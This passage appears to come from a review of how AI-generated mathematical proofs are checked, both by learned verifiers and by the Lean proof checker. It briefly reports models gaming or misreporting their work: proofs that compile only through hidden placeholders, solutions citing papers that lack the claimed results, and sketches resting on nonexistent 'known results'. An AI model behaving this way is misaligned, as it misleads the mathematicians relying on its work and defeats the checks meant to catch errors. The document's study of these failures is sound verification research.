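Yang and colleagues tested ProofVerifier on two collections that other groups had built and graded. On the Open Proof Corpus, training raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version from 70.8% to 75.7%. The 14-billion version gained 8.0 points, to 77.4%, and the 32-billion version gained 11.1 points, to 81.3%. All three also improved on ProofBench, where the 14-billion version gained 8.7 points, to 68.5%, and the 32-billion version gained 12.5 points, to 69.4%.

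The ProofBench scores are less impressive than the gains. Yang and colleagues count a ProofBench proof as correct only if it earned all 7 points. Only about 22% of the proofs earned at least 6, so rejecting everything would be at least 78% accurate. The largest ProofVerifier is less accurate than that. To accept 90% of the correct proofs, it must also accept roughly 35% of the wrong ones, and at most about 40% of the proofs it accepts are correct. Some of these errors come from a difference in grading standards. A proof with 6 points counts as wrong on this test, but the prompt that Yang and colleagues used to label their training data allowed minor omissions.

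They also compared the 8-billion version with OPC-R1-8B, the verifier that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on human labels from the Open Proof Corpus. Both started from the same model:

| | ProofVerifier's own test | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| ProofVerifier, 8 billion parameters | 76.8% | 75.7% |

Each verifier scores higher than the other on its own test. Training improved ProofVerifier almost as much on the other test (4.9 points) as on its own (5.2). It improved OPC-R1-8B by 11.2 points on its own test but made it 7.0 points worse on the other.

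Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and variety of their training data. That is plausible, but OPC-R1-8B may also have learned patterns that only help on its own corpus. For example, rejecting geometry proofs helps on the Open Proof Corpus but not on ProofVerifier's test, because Yang and colleagues removed geometry from all their sources. Human labels from the collection being tested are still very useful, since OPC-R1-8B slightly outperforms a ProofVerifier four times its size on the Open Proof Corpus.

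The missing geometry also makes it unclear how well ProofVerifier checks geometry proofs. The Open Proof Corpus contains geometry problems, but a single overall score can't show how well the verifier handles them. Anyone who wants to use it on geometry proofs should first measure its error rates on them.

To see which kind of variety matters, Yang and colleagues retrained the 8-billion version three times, each time removing one kind of variety from the data:

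| Variety removed | Training data left | Accuracy on ProofVerifier's own test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.8% |
| Ways of prompting for proofs | 32.2% | 69.9% |
| Problem sources | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| Models writing the proofs | 38.7% | 74.1% |

Without varied prompting, the trained verifier scored below the untrained model's 71.6%. This suggests that training on a narrow set of errors can make a verifier less accurate. But each version also lost more than half of its training data, and because the number of training steps stayed the same, the remaining examples were repeated two or three times as often. Training on a random third of the full data would have separated the effects of variety and quantity.

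The amount of training data can't explain the whole pattern, because removing the extra models left less data than removing the extra problem sources but did less harm. These experiments provide little evidence about transfer, though, because the test has the same mix of sources, prompts and models as the full training set. A verifier trained without part of that mix was bound to be at a disadvantage.

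### New writing styles

To test the effect of style alone, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs as forum posts, textbook proofs and research articles while keeping the logical structure. Forum posts are terse and assume a lot of background knowledge, textbook proofs proceed carefully through lemmas and corollaries, and research articles fall in between.

| | Original | Textbook | Research article | Forum post |
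|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6% | 65.2% | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| ProofVerifier, 8 billion parameters | 76.8% | 68.5% | 67.5% | 58.2% |
| Gain in points | 5.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Yang and colleagues describe the verifier as robust to changes of style because it beats the starting model in every style. However, its accuracy falls by 8 to 19 points when proofs are rewritten, a larger drop than the starting model's. On forum-style proofs, it beats the starting model by 1.5 points, or about four proofs out of 238. About 59% of the original proofs are correct. If the same share of the forum-style proofs are correct, accepting all of them would be slightly more accurate than using the verifier.

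The rewriting may have changed whether some proofs are correct, as well as their style. A terse version of a correct proof can omit a necessary step, and a careful rewrite of a wrong proof can accidentally fix it. If some of the original labels are now wrong, they account for part of the drop. People could regrade a sample of the rewritten proofs to estimate how large that part is. Until that is done, the forum result is a good reason not to apply error rates measured on polished solutions to informal notes.

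### Did training teach style or mathematics?

Mahdavi and colleagues trained a Qwen3 verifier on the Open Proof Corpus. It became much better at judging contest proofs but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They suspect that it learned to spot a bad style of proof, and they suggest that it also became better calibrated, meaning here that its threshold for acceptance became more suitable.

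The best support for this comes from a comparison they make only in passing. They ran the verifier with two prompts, a lenient one from the Open Proof Corpus and a strict one from Huang and Yang's repair loop:

| Prompt | Trained? | Precision on proofs | Correct proofs accepted | Precision on final answers | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | no | 22.9% | nearly 100% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
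| Lenient | yes | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict | no | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Strict | yes | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

Changing the prompt helped the untrained model about as much as training did. With the strict prompt, training made the verifier more lenient, so the two prompts gave similar results after training. This would be expected if training mostly moved the threshold for acceptance. Mahdavi and colleagues present the convergence as an advantage because a trained verifier depends less on the wording of its prompt. That is an advantage, but a user could have had most of the benefit of training by choosing a better prompt.

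Gemini wrote most of the correct proofs in this test, so a verifier could also score well by favouring Gemini's way of writing, without checking the reasoning.

There are two reasons not to generalise from this to all trained verifiers. A missing justification is a fault in a proof, so detecting one is part of a verifier's job. The training set was also small and noisy, and Mahdavi and colleagues expect that improving the checking of mathematical content would require harder proofs and longer training. The summary for general readers on the conference page says only that training "does not reliably improve" this ability.

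*LeanPRM* offers a way to test the hypothesis, because it trained verifiers on different labels and evaluated them on four outside benchmarks. On Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, the verifier judges whether a whole competition solution is correct, and the scores below are balanced accuracies. On PRMBench and ProcessBench, it has to find the first wrong step, mostly in easier material.

| Verifier | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
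|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, untrained | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| 4 billion, human step labels | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| 4 billion, Lean's labels | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| 8 billion, untrained | 52.4 | 58.4 | 47.6 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion, Lean's labels | 66.7 | 67.2 | 48.0 | 79.3 |
| 0.6 billion, Lean's labels | 61.8 | 58.4 | 27.7 | 34.9 |

The rise from 37.1 to 72.8 on Hard2Verify exaggerates the improvement. Guessing would score 50, so the untrained model probably lost many points for answers in the wrong format, which count as errors. The verifier trained on human step labels is a fairer comparison because it had also learned the format. The verifier trained on Lean's labels scored 9.7 points higher than that one on Hard2Verify and 9.4 points higher on IMO-GradingBench.

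A stricter threshold seems to explain only part of the second of these gains. The verifier trained on human labels accepted about 89% of the correct proofs and 75% of the wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 57%. As a simple model, assume that a verifier accepts proofs whose internal score is above a threshold, and that the scores of correct and wrong proofs follow bell curves of equal width. The best threshold would then raise this verifier's balanced accuracy to about 61%. The verifier trained on Lean's labels reached 66.4%, so under these assumptions Lean's labels made the verifier better at separating correct proofs from wrong ones, as well as stricter.

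However, a verifier can get better at separating good solutions from bad ones without getting better at checking the mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 8.8 points on IMO-GradingBench but by only 0.4 on PRMBench and not at all on ProcessBench. After training, the smallest model judged whole olympiad solutions clearly better than chance, but it was poor at finding the first error in much easier ones. It was probably responding to features of bad solutions that are visible without following the argument.

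Two examples from the project, both using a version of the 4-billion verifier trained for longer, support this. In one proof, the verifier correctly flagged an induction that the writer had asserted but not carried out, while four commercial models either accepted the step or objected later. The other proof, of an inequality, relied on a false algebraic identity. All four commercial models caught the error, but the trained verifier accepted the proof. Noticing a missing argument was evidently easier for it than expanding and comparing two expressions. The project chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common either kind of mistake is.

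Mahdavi and colleagues' explanation therefore fits their own verifier well, and it probably accounts for part of *LeanPRM*'s gains too. But it is too strong as a general claim about training, because the 4-billion-parameter verifier became 4.9 points better at finding first errors on PRMBench, and an acceptance threshold alone would not locate those errors.

### When two tests disagree about a missing step

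In the ProcessBench column, the verifier trained on Lean's labels trails the one trained on human labels by 8.1 points. *LeanPRM* suggests that most of this gap comes from different labeling conventions rather than a failure to transfer. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid.

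Suppose a six-step solution states a true but unproved fact in step 3 and makes an arithmetic mistake in step 5. The first error is in step 5 under ProcessBench's convention and in step 3 under *LeanPRM*'s. A verifier that answers "step 3" gets no credit on ProcessBench, even though the solution is wrong under both conventions. If step 5 had been right, the whole solution would count as correct on ProcessBench, and the same verifier would lose credit for rejecting it.

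The first disagreement does no harm in selection, but the second does, because the verifier rejects a solution that the user might have been happy with. A single score for finding the first error does not distinguish the two.

*LeanPRM* has some evidence for this explanation. At three points in the longer training run, the number of times the verifier flagged a step before the one marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, so 379 early flags are enough to affect the score noticeably. However, the training data also changed during the run, and nobody has checked how many early flags point to true but unjustified steps. The human step labels also had the advantage of covering the same kind of short solutions as ProcessBench.

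A person should read a few dozen of the disagreements before concluding that a verifier has failed on a new collection. If most of them concern steps that are true but unexplained, clearer instructions about how much detail a proof needs may help more than further training.

### New generators, and a model's own proofs

A stronger generator writes more correct proofs, which raises a verifier's precision, but its remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to find, which lowers it. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and 10% of the candidates are correct. Its precision is 50%. If a stronger generator gets half of its proofs right but the verifier now accepts 40% of the wrong ones, precision rises to 69%. On problems so hard that only 10% of the stronger generator's proofs are correct, precision falls to 20%.

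The tests on outside collections include new generators. *LeanPRM* trained only on errors by Claude models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many of the solutions in Hard2Verify. ProofVerifier did not train on proofs by o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote most of ProofBench. But the problems and grading standards changed at the same time, so the scores can't isolate the effect of a stronger generator. A cleaner test would have several generators attempt the same problems and measure how often the verifier accepts each one's wrong proofs. A verifier can also accept wrong proofs from a weaker generator, as GPT-5 did with seven of 48 by the much weaker GPT-OSS.

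A verifier is most likely to share the mistakes in proofs it wrote itself. The most direct evidence comes from Dekoninck and colleagues, who found that three of four models were least accurate on their own proofs. Results in *LeanPRM* hint at the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the project's proofs and was also one of the models tested as a verifier. It scored between 1.1 points below and 2.1 points above Claude Opus 5 on the four outside benchmarks, but 8.6 points below it on *LeanPRM*'s own test.

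A tendency to miss its own mistakes would explain this, but so would a better fit between Opus 5's habits and Lean's strict labels. Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both did better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no sign of a similar penalty for checking another model from the same family.

Using a model from another company does not fully solve the problem either, since all four of these models mislabelled the same 26 proofs. The longer-trained small verifier labelled eight of the 26 correctly at every step, though it got some of those right because it had learned Lean's conventions. It also mislabelled 12 proofs that all four larger models labelled correctly. A differently trained verifier can therefore add information even if it is less accurate overall.

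Changing the verifier's input may also help. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes work by Dang and colleagues on systems in which one model writes proofs and another grades them. The grader sometimes missed the same basic mistake in a family of related proofs, so they took the doubtful lemma out of the proof and checked it separately, in a fresh context.

### From contests to research

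Research proofs are longer than contest solutions, rely on published results, and often use definitions that only a few specialists know well. The best recent evidence on how experts judge AI-written research proofs comes from First Proof, a project run by mathematicians who collect solved but unpublished problems from colleagues' research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on four AI systems' solutions to ten such problems. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions. Two or three of them read each solution, without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

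The referees' reports describe proofs that are hard for any verifier to judge. The solutions often treated routine parts in great detail and passed over the hardest step, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result, even though the academic teams' systems had tried to check their citations. A verifier that judges a proof by how much of it is carefully justified would rate such solutions too highly.

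One problem is to find the values of p for which a weighted average of independent random variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, is at least p with probability at least p. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, handled several ranges of p correctly but then relied on a false comparison lemma, for which the referees gave an explicit counterexample. It presented this lemma and another key estimate as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the papers cited. All three referees rejected the solution, which had cost $637 to generate. A contest verifier that cannot look up references could not have checked those citations.

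Adding models that check the work seemed to help. ProofCouncil, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same main model as OpenAI's entry, GPT-5.5 Pro, but could also consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). It solved six or seven problems, compared with OpenAI's four or five, at about 27 times the cost. ProofCouncil also did much more work on each problem, so the checking may not account for all the extra successes.

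These results measure complete systems. *Pseudo-Formalization* measured the checkers by turning the referees' reports into a test. It left out one system whose proofs were full of errors and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. The test had 16 proofs, three flawless and 13 needing major revisions, with 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 then looked for the errors, with web access except to the sites that carried the referees' reports.

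GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, or about 13 of the 24, in a single reading. About three quarters of its objections matched something a referee had reported. It found almost nothing more when it reread the whole proof several times, which suggests that it missed the same errors each time.

The paper's own method found more of the errors in the research proofs, 66% in one run and 71% with repeated runs. A model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. In one contest proof, an early proposition showed that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. The mismatch is easy to miss in a long proof but obvious when the two statements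 are side by side.

The lead in a single run is only about three errors, and with 24 errors in total, a rate of 54% is uncertain by almost 20 points either way. The figures also don't show how many bad proofs would have been accepted, because finding one of a proof's two errors is enough to reject it. Missed errors matter more when the verifier's comments guide a repair. Another problem is that GPT-5.5 was mostly checking the work of a closely related model, since three of the four First Proof systems used GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model. Removing the solutions on which referees disagreed probably made the test easier.

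The same paper compares contests and research more directly. With eight runs, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, it found about 60% of the known errors. Differences other than the mathematics also contribute to the drop. The papers are much longer, and their errors had already escaped the authors, while a contest solution may contain obvious blunders. But researchers most need help finding errors that have survived a careful reading.

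These findings are compatible with the result in *QED*, where experts upheld all 17 proofs that the verifier accepted. That verifier was very selective, so its acceptances could be reliable even if it missed some errors in the proofs it rejected.

A third First Proof round, published in October 2026, shows how fast the generators are improving. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed on nine of ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on seven, and the three other systems on four, three and none. It warns against combining these figures with the previous round's because both the problems and the scoring changed.

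Under the new scoring, a system's score depends partly on how well it judges its own work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that scores run from −1 to 1, and declining to submit a proof earns 0. If a correct proof earned 1 and a worthless one −1, a system should submit only when its proof is more likely right than wrong. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and submitted proofs for five others, three of which passed. So it could recognise that some of its work was not good enough, but it still submitted two proofs that fell short.

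Larger tests of research-level checking will take a lot of expert time. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated graders on university-level proofs, took 48 expert evaluators more than 1,000 hours, each grading only problems from their own field. Fewer people are qualified to check research-level proofs. In a Harvard University article, Abouzaid names the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the main findings of the second First Proof round.

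Working mathematicians already use one model to check another. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. The models' objections often save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation because their errors are related. He worries most about an unnoticed extra assumption, or a theorem applied where its conditions fail, in otherwise sensible mathematics.

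He also argues that checking must continue after a system has earned a good reputation. An update, a different subject or a new way of choosing problems could change how well it performs, and nobody would notice without regular audits.

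## When is a formal proof checker the better guide?

A verifier that reads ordinary prose can lose accuracy when the subject, the style or the generator changes. Lean doesn't have this weakness, because it applies the same rules to every formal proof, whoever wrote it. But someone must first write both the problem and the whole proof in Lean's language.

### What an accepted proof guarantees

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO, about sums of powers of binomial coefficients, looks roughly like this in Lean:

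for every k > 0: (for every n > 0, n + 1 divides the sum of C(n, i)^k over i in range(n + 1)) if and only if k is even.

Here range(n + 1) lists the numbers from 0 to n. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that the rest of the system relies on, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms or earlier results and that the steps together prove this statement. The solution that computed eight cases and the valid argument that covers only prime n + 1 would both fail, because neither proves the claim for every n.

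Accepting a Lean file from an untrusted source takes more care. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 open conjectures from Paul Erdős's collected problems. It counts a conjecture as solved only if the submission passes Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the submitted theorem, and every definition it depends on, to be identical to a trusted copy. It permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and it rechecks the entire proof with the kernel, away from the machine the model used.

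The axiom check is necessary because a Lean file can compile even when a placeholder stands in for a missing proof. Listing the axioms a finished proof depends on reveals the placeholder as an extra axiom. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) audited all the compiled proofs in their experiments and found that some depended on a placeholder even though none was visible. For one model on Putnam problems, with 128 attempts per problem, the audit removed 8 proofs found by plain sampling and 19 found by tree search, though Vamshi and Yang don't attribute these numbers to the search method.

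The checker itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that let Lean display a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. Also running independently written checkers reduces this risk.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If someone writes range(n) instead of range(n + 1) when formalizing the USAMO problem, the sum omits its last term. For k = 2 and n = 1 the sum is then 1, which is not divisible by 2, so Lean would accept this as a disproof even though the original theorem is true.

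Real discrepancies can be harder to spot. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on hundreds of open problems. The system found proofs for two Erdős problems about the density of a set of whole numbers, which is the value that the share of numbers up to N in the set approaches as N grows. If the share doesn't approach a single value, mathematicians use its upper or lower limit instead. The proofs used ordinary density, which exposed an ambiguity in the problems' wording. After the wording was changed to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, the system solved the new versions too. It also answered a question from Ben Green's list of open problems for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones.

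Such errors matter more in a large search, because a misstated problem is often easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose that 25 of 500 formal statements are misstated in a way that makes them easy. A system that proves 80% of those and 5% of the other 475 will produce about 44 accepted proofs, 20 of them for the wrong statement. Lean would be correct to accept all of them, but almost half would not answer the original questions.

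Tsoukalas and colleagues guarded against this with conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which a model had translated into Lean. Their system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms, and people reviewed the statements it went on to prove. Checking terms would catch the missing binomial coefficient above, but not an ambiguity about density, because density depends only on behavior in the limit.

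People can also announce more than they have formally proved. OpenAI published a Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published claim was narrower than the one OpenAI had announced.

### Choosing is easy, writing is hard

If the formal statement is right, the false acceptance rate f is effectively zero, so the precision formula gives 100% at any base rate. There is no need to rank candidates, because any accepted proof will do. If each attempt has probability p of producing an accepted proof, k independent attempts succeed with probability

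1 − (1 − p)^k,

which is the oracle ceiling.

However, p can be very small. Suppose 10% of a model's informal proofs are correct, but the model can translate only one in twenty of those into Lean, so p is 0.5%. The chance of getting an accepted proof is then about 27% with 64 attempts and over 99% with 1,000. When 10% of the candidates were correct, selection by ProofVerifier's single verdicts levelled off at a 19% chance of choosing a correct proof, however many candidates it had. If every formal attempt fails, the user also knows that they don't have a proof yet.

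The labels in *LeanPRM* showed that Lean can reject a proof whose mathematics is sound. A sound argument may also fail if it uses a standard theorem that is missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, because the model would have to prove that theorem first. Even a valid formal proof can fail by running out of time. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) gave timed-out proofs longer to run, and 58.1% of those that then got a verdict were valid.

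The resources needed to formally prove contest problems have fallen quickly. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) notes that DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved 56% of PutnamBench, a large set of Putnam problems in Lean, using roughly 500 days of processor time per problem. By November 2026, *Eureka* (2026), which describes a free public proving service, reported token charges of $0.17 per PutnamBench problem, including failed attempts.

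Research proofs are much longer. *LeanMarathon* (2026) needed 8,513 lines of Lean for one paper on an Erdős problem, and the only commercial agent its developers could compare it with failed on both test papers after tens of hours. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days. The Lean version has about 13 million lines, or about 100,000 for each of the 129 pages in Andrew Wiles's original proof, partly because it includes earlier mathematics that Wiles could cite.

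The *de Bruijn factor* is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human-written proof. Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in September 2026 that he suspected this factor is very large in complexity theory, which would explain why people had formalised so few theorems there.

### Searching for proofs of open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection. Several copies of a language model write partial proofs, or *sketches*, and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. The copies share their sketches and can pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, a prover trained specifically for Lean. The search on each problem stops when Lean accepts a complete proof or after 3,000 rounds.

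The system proved 9 of the 353 Erdős statements (2.5%) and 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures (8.9%). The Erdős proofs cost a few hundred dollars each, not counting failed attempts. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per proof. The true cost per proof may well be higher, since unsuccessful searches ran to the limit.

According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine proofs cover seven numbered problems and unambiguously resolve four of them. For the other three, the proofs settle only some of the parts, a variant, or one reading of the question. Every proof is still valid for its formal statement.

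A much simpler system, in which copies of the model worked separately with only Lean's feedback, later also proved all nine statements, but it cost more on the hardest ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried it only on statements the full system had already proved, so the comparison can't show how many of the original 353 it would have proved.

General-purpose models soon did better on the OEIS set. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, August 2026) reports that the best one settled 147 of the same 492 conjectures. This count includes disproofs, while the earlier 44 were proofs that had survived manual review, so the improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

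The 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* are harder, because Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. With a limit of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while four other models resolved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought its total to five, at an overall cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per result. By late October, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 as solved, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI.

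### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

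The next day, the developers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had made four checks:

- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.
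- **The theorem proved.** Volunteers wrote a file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
- **The proof.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

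The checkers worked on an exported file that cannot run code, so malicious instructions hidden in the source could not have affected them. Nobody had to follow the argument, and only the statement and the definitions behind it required mathematical judgement. These are tiny compared with the proof and had been public for some time.

Torres also reports that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, but with a prose proof, someone must still decide whether each objection is right and whether the author can repair the fault.

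### Learned scores inside formal search

Lean's pass-or-fail result helps little in deciding where to search, because nearly every attempt at an open problem fails and a rejection alone doesn't distinguish an almost complete proof from a hopeless one.

One remedy is to get feedback from Lean more often. In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025), Lean checks each step as the model proposes it instead of waiting for a complete proof, which made the model more accurate and efficient. But Lean can accept a step that brings the proof no closer to completion, so judging progress requires another kind of score.

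AlphaProof Nexus gets such a score from a cheaper language model, which ranks sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system combines these rankings into *Elo ratings*, as used in chess, and usually builds on sketches with high ratings. On two of the hardest Erdős problems, the full system cost between a half and a fifth as much as simpler systems. It also had AlphaProof, so the ratings may not account for all of the savings. On the other problems, it was only about half as cost-efficient as the simpler systems.

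Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated sketches from failed searches and found that many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Others relied on "known results" that didn't exist. A prose verifier that rated such arguments highly might return a wrong proof, but here the mistaken ratings only wasted search time, because Lean never accepts a proof with an unproved lemma.

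Vamshi and Yang combine a learned score with Lean's verdicts in a tree search. One model proposes intermediate goals in ordinary language, a second scores each goal from 0 to 1, and a third writes several complete Lean proofs based on the plan so far. The reward for a plan is the second model's score plus the share of the Lean proofs that compile. The search then follows the branch with the highest value of

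Q + √2 × √(ln N_parent / N),

where Q is the branch's average reward, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_parent is the same count for the branch above. The second term gives rarely visited branches a chance.

With 32 proof attempts per problem, the search solved 26 of 659 PutnamBench problems, while independent attempts by the same prover solved 18. With 128 attempts, the search solved 36 and independent attempts solved 22. Each attempt is a proof of the whole theorem, so Lean adds nothing to the reward until one succeeds, and until then only the learned score distinguishes good plans from bad ones.

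Learned scores can also save time on checking. Milikic and colleagues trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. Their two-stage predictor was right 87.8% of the time and handled 4.2 times as many proofs per second as their Lean setup, though it ran on different hardware. It kept 97.4% of the valid proofs, which implies that it accepted about 19% of the invalid ones. If only 9% of proofs were valid, as in one of their two test sets, about two thirds of the proofs it accepted would be invalid.

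That would be too unreliable for a final verdict, but it is good enough for choosing which proofs to check first in Lean. On that test set, Milikic and colleagues looked at groups of attempts that contained at least one valid proof. Checking only the top-ranked attempt found a valid proof in 57.2% of the groups, compared with 47.9% for a random choice.

*Seed-Prover 1.5*, from ByteDance, uses natural-language reasoning to avoid work on false lemmas. A *sketch model* breaks a theorem into lemmas, and Lean confirms that they would together prove the theorem. During the sketch model's training, a natural-language prover checks each lemma, and the whole sketch counts as a failure if any lemma is judged false. The developers found this more efficient than disproving lemmas in Lean. The natural-language prover can reject a good sketch by wrongly judging a lemma false, but Lean still won't accept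 a proof of any false lemma it misses.

When the system runs, a Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma, and the sketch model revises the sketch if a lemma turns out to be false. The full system solved 88% of PutnamBench, while the Lean prover alone solved 54%. The full system also used more computation, so the decomposition may not explain all of the improvement.

### How well models rank formal proofs

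*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well models judge Lean proofs. Each of its 250 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect proof of an olympiad-level problem. Some incorrect proofs differ from a correct one by a single changed variable or assumption. Others have comments defending the faulty reasoning, are needlessly long, or use Python where Lean is required.

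The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the correct proof a higher score in 70.1% of pairs when it scored the proofs separately. When it compared them directly, it chose correctly in 59.8%. In the direct comparison, a model must choose the correct proof in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. The best specialised Lean prover scored 24.4% on this test. Ulusan and colleagues explain that training a model to write proofs doesn't teach it to detect errors, though these provers may also have become worse at following grading instructions.

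Claude Opus 4.5 also generated the benchmark's errors, which could have made them easier or harder for it to recognise. A more basic limitation is that Lean can already separate correct proofs from wrong ones. A search needs a way to rank failed attempts by how close they are to success, and none of the pairs tests that.

### Should only formal proofs count?

Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, comes close to saying that a formal proof checker is the better guide. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he recalls that nine years ago he lost trust in many human mathematicians on technical details. When he heard of an important new counterexample in 2026, he first asked whether anyone had formalised it in Lean.

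Relying on a formal proof checker makes most sense when the proof is too long to read, the statement is short and carefully vetted, and the generator can produce many plausible but wrong attempts. But it would exclude much of mathematics, because a problem qualifies only if someone can state it with Mathlib's definitions or a few new ones. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that formal tests may substantially underestimate what models can prove.

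Other critics object to relying on certificates even when they are correct. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complains that nobody can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The Lean community later published checks that largely address the objection about correctness but not the one about understanding.

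Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a more moderate case in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians learn by trying and failing to refute a claim, and that a certificate lets them skip that work. Buzzard trusts Lean, but he told The Next Web, in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that we learn nothing about mathematics from the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

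A prose explanation of a formal proof still has to be checked. GPT-6 Astra used an argument about matrices to disprove Erdős's Problem 1, which concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. While trying to understand the Lean proof, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural, and published a detailed sketch. Lean has certified the original argument but not Bloom's version, so readers of his sketch must check it themselves or ask a model to help.
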